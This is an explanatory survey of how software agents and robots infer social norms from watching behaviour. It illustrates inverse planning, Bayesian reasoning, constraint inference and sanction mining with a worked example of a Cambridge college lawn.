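# How Computational Agents Infer Social Norms from Observed Behaviour

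## Norms and the problem of learning them by watching

A visitor to a Cambridge college wants to reach a staircase on the far side of the court. The shortest way is across a lawn. There is no fence or sign, but everyone keeps to the path round the edge, even people with heavy bags and people who are plainly late. After a few minutes the visitor goes round too, guessing that the college has a rule against walking on the grass.

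Since about 2007, researchers in multi-agent systems (groups of software agents or robots that act in a shared environment) have tried to build agents that can make that kind of guess, inferring a norm from behaviour. In the usual set-up, a newcomer joins an established group without knowing its rules and has to work them out from what the others do and how they react to one another.

The visitor's guess would be right but incomplete at some real colleges. The guidance in Selwyn College's *college gardens* reserves two court lawns for senior members. Everyone may sit on the other lawns in reasonably dry weather but should keep off them when it is wet, frosty or snowing. Someone who watched one court on one afternoon would miss most of these rules.

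### What a norm is

A norm is a rule, shared by a group, that classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) similarly describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. An observer must therefore learn to whom a rule applies and when, as well as what it requires.

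Some researchers include enforcement in the definition of a norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, which are responses by others that penalise an action or signal disapproval of it. Their simulated world, *NormGym*, tests whether a newcomer can learn a community's hidden rule. The definition suits such an experiment but is too narrow as a general account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites older studies of norms that carry no sanctions, and adds that people often keep conforming when there is almost no chance of being caught. It seems better to treat sanctions as evidence of a norm than as part of its definition.

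Deontic logic, the logic of duties, sorts norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. As Alcaraz explains in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), this lets a program check an agent's conduct against a set of norms. At Selwyn, for example, anyone who wants to give a garden party has an obligation to book it through an office and get the Dean's approval, and there is a prohibition on walking on the lawn. A permission is an exception to an obligation or a prohibition, such as the one that lets senior members cross the lawn.

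Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, define each obligation or prohibition by a context and a condition. In their example, a ban on passing through London on any journey, the context is the task of travelling from one place to another and the condition is being in London. A traveller who flies from Aberdeen to Paris by way of London breaks the rule, but someone who is in London outside such a journey does not.

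Permissions are harder to see from outside, because a permission changes behaviour only where it lifts some other rule. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, give the example of a robot arm that moves coloured blocks between zones. If no rule restricts green triangles, the robot will behave the same with or without a permission to put them in zone 1. The lawn presents another difficulty, because a visitor who sees somebody walk across it may have seen either a violation of the rule or a senior member using the exception.

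### Habits, tastes, hazards and conveniences

How often people do something is a poor guide to whether they must. In some societies nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is only a statistical regularity, because it does not depend on what people expect of one another. A norm can also persist when few people follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of a social circle in which one ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although few people still do. And a norm can shape behaviour without anyone visibly following it. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found none and concluded that the Ik had no sharing norm, even though that norm was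 why they hunted alone.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, described in the same entry, people who follow a norm believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to conform. Brushing one's teeth requires neither belief. A newcomer has trouble learning norms by watching because it can observe behaviour but not beliefs.

A private preference can also look like obedience. Someone with hay fever keeps off grass everywhere and does not mind who else walks on it. His behaviour is easy to discount if the observer also sees him in other places, but a habit is much harder to discount when it occurs alongside a real rule. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built such a case with a debating community of language-model agents. The community enforces one rule, that a message must contain a certain symbol. The messages also contain habits that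 nobody enforces, such as using the invented word "velmish". A newcomer that only reads the messages sees the symbol and the word together. The two differ in how the community treats a message that lacks one of them, and an observer that ignores this can easily infer a false norm.

A norm should be easy to distinguish from a physical constraint that makes an action impossible, because agents can break a norm. Li and colleagues build their simulation on this difference. Walls block movement, whereas an agent can take a forbidden step and gets a red cross afterwards. But many physical constraints only discourage an action. Drivers may avoid a road because it is full of potholes, and from a distance this looks the same as avoiding it because of a ban. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that every agent, including the newcomer, knows the available routes and the potholes, so any avoidance that these don't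 explain points to a rule. Without that knowledge, the newcomer would mistake avoidance of potholes for obedience to a rule. Selwyn's pond is a harder case, because the water is deep and the college also forbids anyone to enter it. Watching people stay out cannot reveal the rule, because the danger alone would keep them out.

That leaves conventions that people follow only for convenience. The philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, which persists because nobody gains by departing from it alone. When a telephone call drops, both people get a busy signal if they both ring back, and they don't talk if they both wait. The convention that the original caller rings back solves this, and each person has a selfish reason to follow it. By contrast, conforming to a social norm is almost never in the individual's immediate interest,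 as when the walker loses time by going round the lawn.

Driving on the right is a hard example because it solves a coordination problem, yet people also blame those who drive on the left. Lewis thought that conventions would tend to become norms in this way, because each person knows that the others expect and prefer conformity and will reproach anyone who deviates. Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough to make conventions norms by nature, because rational agents could keep up a convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. If she is right, two groups could behave identically on every ordinary day even though only one of them had a norm. To tell the groups apart, an observer would need to see what happens when someone deviates, or see people conform where coordination gives them no reason to, such as on an empty road at night, although habit might also explain that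 conformity.

### Why the newcomer cannot simply be told

Selwyn publishes its garden rules, so a visitor could read them. Similarly, much early work on agent societies relied on human designers to write the norms into the system. Oren and Meneguzzi list the assumptions behind many such systems: the norms are fixed at design time, agents that join learn all of them at once, membership does not change, and every agent knows the norms in force. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent needs a way to find out the norms for itself.

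In an open multi-agent system, where agents may join or leave at any time, there are usually several obstacles to telling a newcomer the norms. Even when someone has written the norms down, limited bandwidth can make it hard to send them all. The newcomer and the group may lack a shared ontology, meaning a common vocabulary of objects and actions, so the newcomer could not interpret a rule it received. Many norms are also implicit, so there is no text to send. Wynn and colleagues add that norms differ between groups, can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction, and are often incompletely articulated even by people who follow them. Li and colleagues give the example of a new member of staff at a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents and when they may change the television channel. A care robot in the same building would face the same problem.

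*Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) calls it unrealistic to suppose that an agent joining a group knows nothing about its norms. In that model, the agent starts with a set of possible normative systems and has to find out which one is in force. A language model starts with much more knowledge, since its training text describes many social customs. This knowledge is useful in practice but complicates experiments, because the model may recall a familiar custom and appear to have learned it from observation. Wynn and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore both use arbitrary rules that the model is unlikely to have seen before.

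### Identification, synthesis and emergence

Norm identification, also called norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection, means working out which norms already hold in a group. It differs from norm synthesis, in which a designer or central authority creates the rules. In the versions of synthesis that Cranefield and Dhiman describe, a central authority or a set of trusted advisers monitors the system, detects when undesired states require a change of norms, generates better norms and broadcasts them to the agents. Synthesis succeeds if the undesired states become rare, while identification succeeds if the rule the observer infers matches the group's, even if that rule serves no purpose.

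Norm emergence is the process by which rules arise among agents without anyone designing them. Norm identification can be part of this process. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), agents driven by a language model turn their observations of others into written thoughts and identify any normative information in them. Each agent stores this information in a personal database, initially marked as neither active nor valid. Each agent identifies norms individually, and norms emerge in the population when many agents do this and act on the results.

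Multi-agent researchers began studying norm identification fairly late. Most earlier work studied how norms regulate agents that already know them. Around 2007 the EMIL project began to model how an agent recognises a norm in the interactions around it, and by 2010 simulated agents could watch a virtual restaurant and infer that customers should tip. Later studies covered transport networks, robots, and how proper conduct differs between a library and a boardroom.

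### From watching to acting

Most of the methods follow the same steps, even when their designers do not list them separately. The newcomer observes what others do and in what circumstances. It notices behaviour that the others' own goals do not explain, such as the detour round the grass. This requires inverse planning, which means inferring the goals, beliefs or constraints that would make an action sensible. The newcomer then proposes candidate norms, which are rules that might explain the behaviour, such as "keep off this lawn", "keep off all lawns" or "walk only on stone". It ranks these by the evidence and acts on the best one, or on several at once if it cannot decide.

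Acting on a learned rule tests whether it carries over to new places. The visitor who has learned to go round one lawn still has to decide what to do in the next court. At Selwyn, for example, the grass may be open to everyone. Li and colleagues test this with a newcomer that interacts with a community for 200 steps and revises a written belief about the norm as it goes. They then freeze the belief, and the newcomer has to follow the norm both in the familiar layout and in one it has never seen. It also pursues its own task throughout, so some of its evidence comes from its own mistakes. In Cranefield and Dhiman's approach, the learner instead identifies the norm before trying it out.

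For the ranking step, many methods use Bayes' rule. In words, belief in a hypothesis after the evidence should be proportional to belief in it beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence. With *h* for a candidate norm and *e* for the observed behaviour:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Here P(*h*) is the prior, the belief in hypothesis *h* before seeing the evidence *e*. P(*e* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*h* | *e*) is the posterior, the belief in the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. P(*e*), the overall probability of the evidence, is the same for every hypothesis, so it does not affect their ranking.

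One hypothesis should be that there is no norm at all. Cranefield and Dhiman give it half of the prior probability, more than any single rule receives. The visitor to the college might reason in the same way, since most grass has no rule attached. But if this lawn had none, a steady stream of people would be unlikely to take the long way round, so each further person who does is evidence against the no-norm hypothesis, provided they are not just following one another. The likelihood must also allow for violations, because people sometimes break norms that do exist. An observer that gave zero probability to any breach would have to abandon a true rule the first time somebody cut across.

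To measure how well an observer has done, researchers use precision, the share of inferred norms that are real, and recall, the share of real norms that the observer inferred. For example:

- The group has four norms: keep off the lawn, play no ball games, stay out of the pond, book garden parties.
- The observer infers three: keep off the lawn, play no ball games, carry an umbrella.
- Two of its three are real, so precision is 2/3; it found two of the four, so recall is 1/2.

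Counting rules in this way has a drawback, because differently worded rules can have the same effect. If the only green block on the table is square, a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 has the same effect as a ban on putting any green block there. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore use behavioural versions of both measures. They generate many task runs that comply with the inferred norm and many that comply with the true one, then compare the two sets. Behavioural precision is the share of the first set that the true norm would allow. Behavioural recall is roughly the share of behaviour allowed by the true norm that the inferred norm also allows.

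The two versions of precision and recall can move in opposite directions. Suppose an observer finds every real prohibition but also infers one that doesn't exist. If we count rules, its recall is perfect but its precision falls. If we measure behaviour instead, its precision is perfect because it never does anything wrong, but its recall falls because it avoids things it was free to do.

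## Inverse planning: when surprising behaviour points to a norm

People who go round the college lawn take longer than they would by crossing it, and those with heavy bags also make more effort. Their behaviour is informative because of this extra time and effort. If the path round the edge were the quickest way to the staircase, everybody would take it with or without a rule, and the visitor would learn nothing about the rule by watching.

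Inverse planning makes this reasoning exact. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do, while the observer works backwards from the action to the reasons for it. Machine-learning researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning when they use it to recover a reward function, which scores actions by how much the agent wants them.

### From costs to probabilities

The observer first needs a model of how other people plan. For each hypothesis about a walker, such as "there is a norm against crossing", the model gives a value to every available action. The lawn example has only two actions, each with a value of minus its cost. For longer tasks, researchers usually represent the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The value of an action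 then includes the rewards likely to follow.

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. People are less reliable, so many models use a Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones:

P(*a* | *h*) = exp(β*V*(*a*, *h*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*, *h*))

Here *V*(*a*, *h*) is the value of action *a* if hypothesis *h* is true, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. β sets how closely the agent follows its own interests. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. With β = 1, lowering an action's value by one unit divides its odds by about 2.7.

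Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, with these probabilities as the likelihoods.

### The lawn in numbers

Suppose crossing the lawn takes a walker 5 units of time and effort, and going round takes 9. If there is a norm against crossing, breaking it adds a penalty of 10, in guilt or expected trouble. One walker in ten privately dislikes grass, which adds a penalty of 10 for crossing whatever the rules are. Before watching anyone, the visitor gives the norm a probability of 1 in 100.

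With β = 1, a walker who has no reason to avoid the grass takes the detour with probability exp(−9) / (exp(−9) + exp(−5)) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) = 0.018. The same formula covers the other cases:

| Walker's situation | Cost of crossing | Cost of detour | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm, no dislike of grass | 5 | 9 | 0.0180 |
| No norm, dislikes grass | 15 | 9 | 0.9975 |
| Norm, no dislike of grass | 15 | 9 | 0.9975 |
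| Norm, dislikes grass | 25 | 9 | 1.0000 |

The visitor cannot tell who dislikes grass, and so has to average over the two kinds of walker:

- P(detour | norm) = 0.9 × 0.9975 + 0.1 × 1.0000 = 0.9978
- P(detour | no norm) = 0.9 × 0.0180 + 0.1 × 0.9975 = 0.1159

A detour is therefore 0.9978 / 0.1159 = 8.6 times as probable if the norm exists as if it does not. The visitor starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the norm exists, and each new walker who goes round multiplies those odds by 8.6. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

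| Different walkers who detour | Odds on the norm | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/99 = 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 8.6/99 = 0.087 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 8.6²/99 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 8.6³/99 = 6.4 | 0.87 |

The result is very different if one walker makes all three detours. A person who dislikes grass on Monday still dislikes it on Wednesday, so the visitor has to work out the probability of three detours for each kind of walker before averaging:

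- P(three detours | norm) = 0.9 × 0.9975³ + 0.1 × 1.0000³ = 0.9933
- P(three detours | no norm) = 0.9 × 0.0180³ + 0.1 × 0.9975³ = 0.0993

The ratio is now 10.0, so the odds are 10.0/99 = 0.10 and belief in the norm is 0.09. One detour already made it likely that this walker has some reason to avoid the grass. More detours by the same person give almost no evidence about whether that reason is a rule or a taste, and even after ten detours belief would still be 0.09. The visitor should be about 91 per cent sure that there is no norm and that this walker dislikes grass.

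These figures are invented, and changing some of them changes the result considerably. If half of all walkers disliked grass, three different walkers would raise belief in the norm only to 0.07. If people chose more carelessly, with β at 0.25, the same three walkers would raise it to 0.15. An observer who misjudges how common a taste is, or how carefully people choose, can be confident about a norm and still be wrong.

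### What surprise can and cannot show

Surprise measures how badly the observer's current model predicted an action:

surprise(*a*) = −ln P(*a* | current model)

A visitor who knows of no reason to avoid the grass gives the detour a probability of 0.018, so its surprise is 4.0. For a visitor who is certain of the norm, the surprise is about 0.002. When surprise is high, the observer's model may be missing something, and it is worth looking for another explanation.

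Surprising behaviour supports a norm only if the norm would have made that behaviour less surprising than the alternatives do. Surprise alone is not enough. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a surprise of 69, but a jumbled sequence gives no reason to doubt the coin. A walker who crossed the court backwards would surprise the visitor, but a ban on walking on the grass would not make walking backwards any more likely.

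In the lawn calculation, a detour has a surprise of 2.155 without a norm, allowing for people who dislike grass, and 0.002 with one. Each walker who detours therefore adds 2.15, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 8.6, to the support for the norm. The norm starts 4.6 behind, which is the natural logarithm of the 99-to-1 odds against it. Two walkers add 4.3, which leaves the norm slightly less likely than not, and a third makes it more likely than not.

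Unsurprising behaviour does not show that there is no norm. A person whose staircase is on the near side of the court never has a reason to cross the lawn, so they would behave the same way whether or not a norm forbade it.

### Do people reason like this?

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people understand norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, whereas desires vary from person to person. If so, people can pool evidence about a norm from several strangers without first working out what each one likes. In the paper's example, set in a cafeteria in a foreign country, one person walks across the room to return a tray, while another leaves a tray behind and gets scolded.

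They tested the idea on 200 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone read two short illustrated stories. In one, which involves a possible obligation, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, which involves a possible prohibition, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

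For each story, four groups of participants supplied the inputs to a Bayesian calculation. They judged how likely the norm and the characters' desires were to begin with, and how likely each action would be given a desire, a norm or both. Another group, of about fifty people, judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what the characters did. Tan and Ong put the inputs through five rival models and compared the results with this last group's judgements. The last two columns give the correlations:

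| Model | Role of the norm | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Affects actions directly and also changes desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Affects actions directly and leaves desires alone | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Affects actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | None | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | Sole influence on actions | 0.384 | 0.461 |

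The lawn calculation is a joint-effect model because it assumes that a walker's dislike of grass is independent of the rule. Participants' own inputs count against that assumption, since they thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm of returning trays. They also thought the norm would make returning it more likely whatever the person wanted, which counts against desire mediation. Both findings favour the fully connected model, but in the tray story that model fitted the final judgements less well than either of its two main rivals.

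It did better on litter. The desire-mediation model overestimated the norm's probability after Avery dropped the paper, because it attributed the breach mainly to Avery's wish to drop it. Averaged over both stories, the fully connected model scored 0.939, the joint-effect model 0.931 and the desire-mediation model 0.905. Tan and Ong prefer the fully connected model because of this result and the inputs. The gap between the top two is very small, especially as the correlations seem to rest on only eight average judgements per story. The desires-only score for trays is hard to interpret, since a model without a norm has no obvious way to predict judgements about one. The safest reading is probably that people take both norms and desires into account, but exactly how the two are related is still open.

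People combined evidence from both characters. In each story, participants' belief in the norm fell when the actor broke it and rose again if the onlooker objected. But the norms were familiar, and Tan and Ong report that many participants were certain of them before anyone in the story had acted. The study shows that people's conclusions roughly follow from their own assumptions. Tan and Ong suggest using a more alien setting to test whether people could also identify an unfamiliar norm from a few observations.

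### Searching for the rule

In these stories the experimenters named the norm, so participants only had to judge whether it existed. A robot in a new building would have to search through many places and actions that might be off limits. Norm-augmented Markov games build shared rules into a model of several agents planning at once, but most research on this search problem starts with a single agent. In this research, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer knows the agent's reward and tries to infer the constraints, meaning the states or actions that the agent always avoids.

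*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints from the better routes that demonstrators didn't take. If demonstrators are competent and we know what they are minimising, any better route must break a constraint. The method generates such routes and looks for a forbidden region that the demonstrated routes avoid and the better ones enter, though often many regions would fit.

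To rank the possibilities, Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Boltzmann rule to whole routes. For a route ξ with total reward *R*(ξ) and a set of constraints *C*,

P(ξ | *C*) = exp(β*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*) if ξ breaks no constraint in *C*, and 0 otherwise.

*Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(β*R*) over all the routes that *C* allows. Each ban removes some routes from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. For example, a complete ban on crossing the lawn raises the probability of the detour from 0.018 to 1. Since the method gives all constraints the same prior, the best constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. It takes as much as possible out of the sum without removing any route that somebody took.

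This criterion is flawed because a ban on everything that nobody did would fit best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. They prove that the constraints chosen this way remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

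A test of the method used a grid of 81 squares and 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it selected were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which agents would hardly ever have done anyway because the goal was to the right. The method inferred fewer false constraints as the number of demonstrations increased. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it could match the observed behaviour closely and still infer many false constraints.

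Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had already estimated how people trade off distance from earlier walks through the empty space. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three clear ones. It would have produced the same result if the volunteers had been avoiding that patch of floor out of politeness, because the formula does not distinguish between a rule and an object.

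A more important weakness for norms is that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. It therefore suits physical barriers such as walls better than rules that people sometimes break.

### Larger worlds and mixed motives

A robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously cannot check every state and action separately. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to estimate whether each combination of state and action is allowed. Their example of the problem has two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. A learner whose simulator contains no lion would take the short bridge, but if it sees an expert take the long one, it can conclude that something is wrong with the short one without knowing what.

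Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that find it easier to run backwards than forwards. The experts never went back beyond a certain line. Learners that inferred this constraint performed about as well as the experts, and so did those using a rival method adapted from imitation learning. But when the learned constraints were transferred to other robots, one of them with two disabled legs, only those from Anwar and colleagues' method allowed expert-level performance. Robots using the rival's constraints committed no violations, but they earned less reward than if they had ignored constraints altogether, because the rival method had forbidden too much. In the terms used for norms, the rival method had perfect behavioural precision but poor behavioural recall.

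The designers helped the transfer to one of the new robots by retraining the network to consider only position. A newcomer in a human group, however, has to work out for itself which features of a situation a rule is about.

All these methods require a known reward, because different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Researchers therefore usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one way to do this, which is to subtract a penalty for each constraint added.

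Watching people do different tasks also helps. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) found that constraint learning tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, and they countered this by combining demonstrations of several tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. But people may visit a place during one task that they had no reason to visit during another, and the learner can then drop it from the list of possible bans.

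*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the problem with a known reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and tried to learn shared constraints and individual preferences together, which is closer to the visitor's problem. Their simulated grid had two kinds of walker, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The learner received ten routes from each kind, shuffled and unlabelled.

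The program repeatedly estimates which kind of walker produced each route, estimates what each kind prefers, and adds constraints that make the full set of routes more probable. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither kind of walker had happened to visit. Different preferences reduce this error only if they lead walkers to different places, so a square that suits nobody will still look forbidden. The program also considers only unvisited squares as possible constraints, so, like the earlier method, it has trouble when walkers break a rule.

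### Can behaviour reveal a reason at all?

Every inference so far has assumed that people choose roughly in line with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot justify that assumption, and that without it behaviour reveals nothing about goals. The argument runs as follows:

1. The most an observer can learn by watching is a person's policy, meaning what that person would do in every situation.
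2. A policy is the product of two hidden things: a reward function, and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.
3. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.
4. So behaviour rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner or the reward.
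5. A preference for simple explanations does not fill the gap, because some absurd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as any combination could be.
6. The combination that we would recognise as sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones.
7. The observer therefore needs assumptions that it cannot get from behaviour or from simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

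A short program can construct absurd combinations of reward and planner from the policy. A walker might want nothing and go round the lawn by rote, want at each step exactly what he does at that step, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action by his own standards. Since applying the planner to the reward must generate the policy, no combination can be much simpler than the policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity, so a preference for simpler explanations cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite.

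Some of these steps are more secure than others. The proof that a suitable planner exists takes one line. The results about simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program, hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could devise a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, though such a language would have the answer built in. Their claim that sensible explanations are complicated is a conjecture. To support it, they point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

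In the lawn example, any aversion to breaking the norm is part of what the walker cares about, so the argument applies to norms as well as to private goals. A man who walks around the lawn may be obeying a rule, but he may also be following the route he learned on his first day, or may never have noticed the shorter way across. Habit and oversight are ordinary explanations, unlike the far-fetched idea that he wants to cross but always does the opposite of what he wants.

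### Known tasks, many walkers and simple rules

The observer often knows what people are trying to do. Someone carrying a suitcase from the gate to a staircase presumably wants to reach the staircase. Knowing the goal helps a good deal, but it doesn't show whether the detour reflects a rule or a mistake. An observer using the Boltzmann rule decides between the two by assuming that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. However, people's mistakes are often systematic, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which repeated errors of the same kind led to wrong inferences by methods that assumed random noise.

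*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. A wrong model can still give a right answer, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. An observer can also compare behaviour in different settings, as Scobee and Sastry did by first recording people walking through the empty space. The visitor could watch whether the same people go round the grass in a public park. If they do, habit or taste becomes a more likely explanation. This comparison assumes that people plan in the same way in both places. Behaviour alone cannot prove that, but it is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of their biases.

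Watching many people also helps to rule out private quirks, because unrelated people are unlikely to share one, as the jump from 0.09 to 0.87 showed. It can't rule out other causes that the walkers share. Suppose the visitor also gives a 1 in 20 chance to the lawn being waterlogged, which would add the same cost of 10 for everyone. After three different walkers detour, belief in the norm is only 0.16, while belief in waterlogging is 0.81. Watching more walkers wouldn't help, because both explanations make the detour equally likely, so the ratio between them stays at five to one. The visitor would learn more by prodding the grass. A bias shared by all the walkers would cause the same problem and be harder to check.

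Simplicity helps once the observer has settled how people plan and what they want. The constraint methods then prefer one ban to ten when either would explain the routes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer cannot also use simplicity to settle how people plan, but they do not refute its use in choosing between constraints.

If an agent is software, an observer can also read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please Bob by losing and think from his confidence that his are better. Both explanations fit the call, but her program might show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the observer has to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that.

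People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many normative assumptions. A language model can learn some of these assumptions from human writing, which is one reason to use one to generate the hypotheses for inverse planning.

The argument is also less damaging for a newcomer than for a machine meant to give people what they want. It assumes the observer knows what people do in every situation, including how they would treat somebody who crossed the lawn. With that knowledge, a newcomer could stay out of trouble without learning why the others go round. A real newcomer has seen a few people in one court and has to guess the rest, which depends on why they go round. If they only dislike wet grass, the newcomer can expect them to cross on a dry day and not to complain if he crosses now. If the college has a rule, somebody may well object.

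## Compliance, violations and sanctions as evidence

Suppose a student cuts across the lawn with a football under one arm and a cigarette in his hand, and a porter shouts at him from the lodge. Wet ground would explain the detours as well as a rule would, but it would hardly explain the porter's anger. The visitor is too far away to make out the words, so can be fairly sure that the student has done something wrong but not what it was. The porter may be objecting to the student walking on the grass, to the ball or the cigarette, or to something the student failed to do, such as signing in at the lodge.

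A single sanction shows that the person sanctioned breached someone's standard, but others in the group may not share that standard. *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, by Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, separates a group's norms from personal norms, which are standards that one agent holds and may punish others for breaching. A college porter who angrily reprimands a student, for example, may be enforcing a personal norm rather than a college rule.

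### What a rebuke is worth, and what silence is worth

The visitor can put a number on the porter's shout. Let *q* be the chance that somebody notices a breach and punishes it, and *f* the chance that somebody scolds a walker who has broken no rule. When a walker crosses, a rebuke multiplies the odds on the norm by *q*/*f*, and the absence of a rebuke multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 1 in 100, which is again an invented figure:

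| Chance that a breach brings a rebuke | Odds after a rebuke | Odds after no rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 5 | × 0.96 |
| 50% | × 50 | × 0.51 |
| 90% | × 90 | × 0.10 |

If the porter catches one crossing in twenty, one shout still multiplies the odds that the norm exists by five, but it takes 17 unpunished crossings to halve them. If he catches nine in ten, one unpunished crossing cuts the odds to a tenth. So an unpunished act is good evidence against a prohibition only where people usually notice and punish breaches, and a newcomer seldom knows whether they do. Unpunished crossings also tend to cluster. Nobody gets shouted at while the porter is at lunch, so ten crossings in that hour give the visitor little more evidence than one.

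The crossing itself is also evidence against the norm, whatever follows it, because a norm makes crossing rarer. Under the earlier assumptions about the lawn, only two walkers in a thousand would break the norm, so a crossing is about 400 times as likely without the norm as with it. That is enough to cancel the support from nearly three detours. If three in ten walkers broke the norm, a crossing would be only about three times as likely without it.

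Compliance is much easier to observe than sanctions, since people in most groups follow the rules most of the time. But habit, taste or a hazard may explain the same behaviour equally well. Sanctions are stronger evidence of a norm, but they become scarce where the norm works well because there are few violations to punish. Early methods of norm identification mostly relied on either compliance or sanctions.

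### Mining the moments before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, worked from sanctions. Their agents stroll about a simulated park, eat, and sometimes drop litter. A few of them object to litter and yell or shake their heads at anyone who drops it. The others have to work out what the yelling is about. For this they use association-rule mining, a technique for finding things that occur together in a large set of records, such as products that shoppers buy on the same trip. It has four steps:

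1. Each agent records what it sees others do, with the time and the agents involved, and keeps the record for a fixed period, such as the last 20 time steps.
2. When it sees a sanction, it takes the last few events before it that involve the punisher or the offender. The number of events is the window, often three.
3. It collects these windows and works out what share of them contains each event, then each pair of events in order, then each longer sequence. Any sequence whose share reaches a chosen threshold becomes a candidate norm.
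4. It asks another agent nearby whether the candidate is a norm, and if the answer is no it tries the next one.

The third step saves effort by building longer sequences only from shorter ones already found to be common enough, since a sequence can't be more common than its parts. It also allows an event to repeat within a sequence, because a norm can depend on how many times something happens. A group might tolerate one dropped wrapper but not two, and an auction house might forbid anyone who has won three items of a kind to bid for a fourth.

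The paper works through ten windows of three events each. The shares come out like this:

| Sequence before the sanction | Share of the ten windows |
|---|---|
| eat | 100% |
| litter | 100% |
| eat, then litter | 100% |
| litter, then eat | 50% |
| move | 40% |
| eat, litter, eat | 30% |
| litter, eat, litter | 20% |

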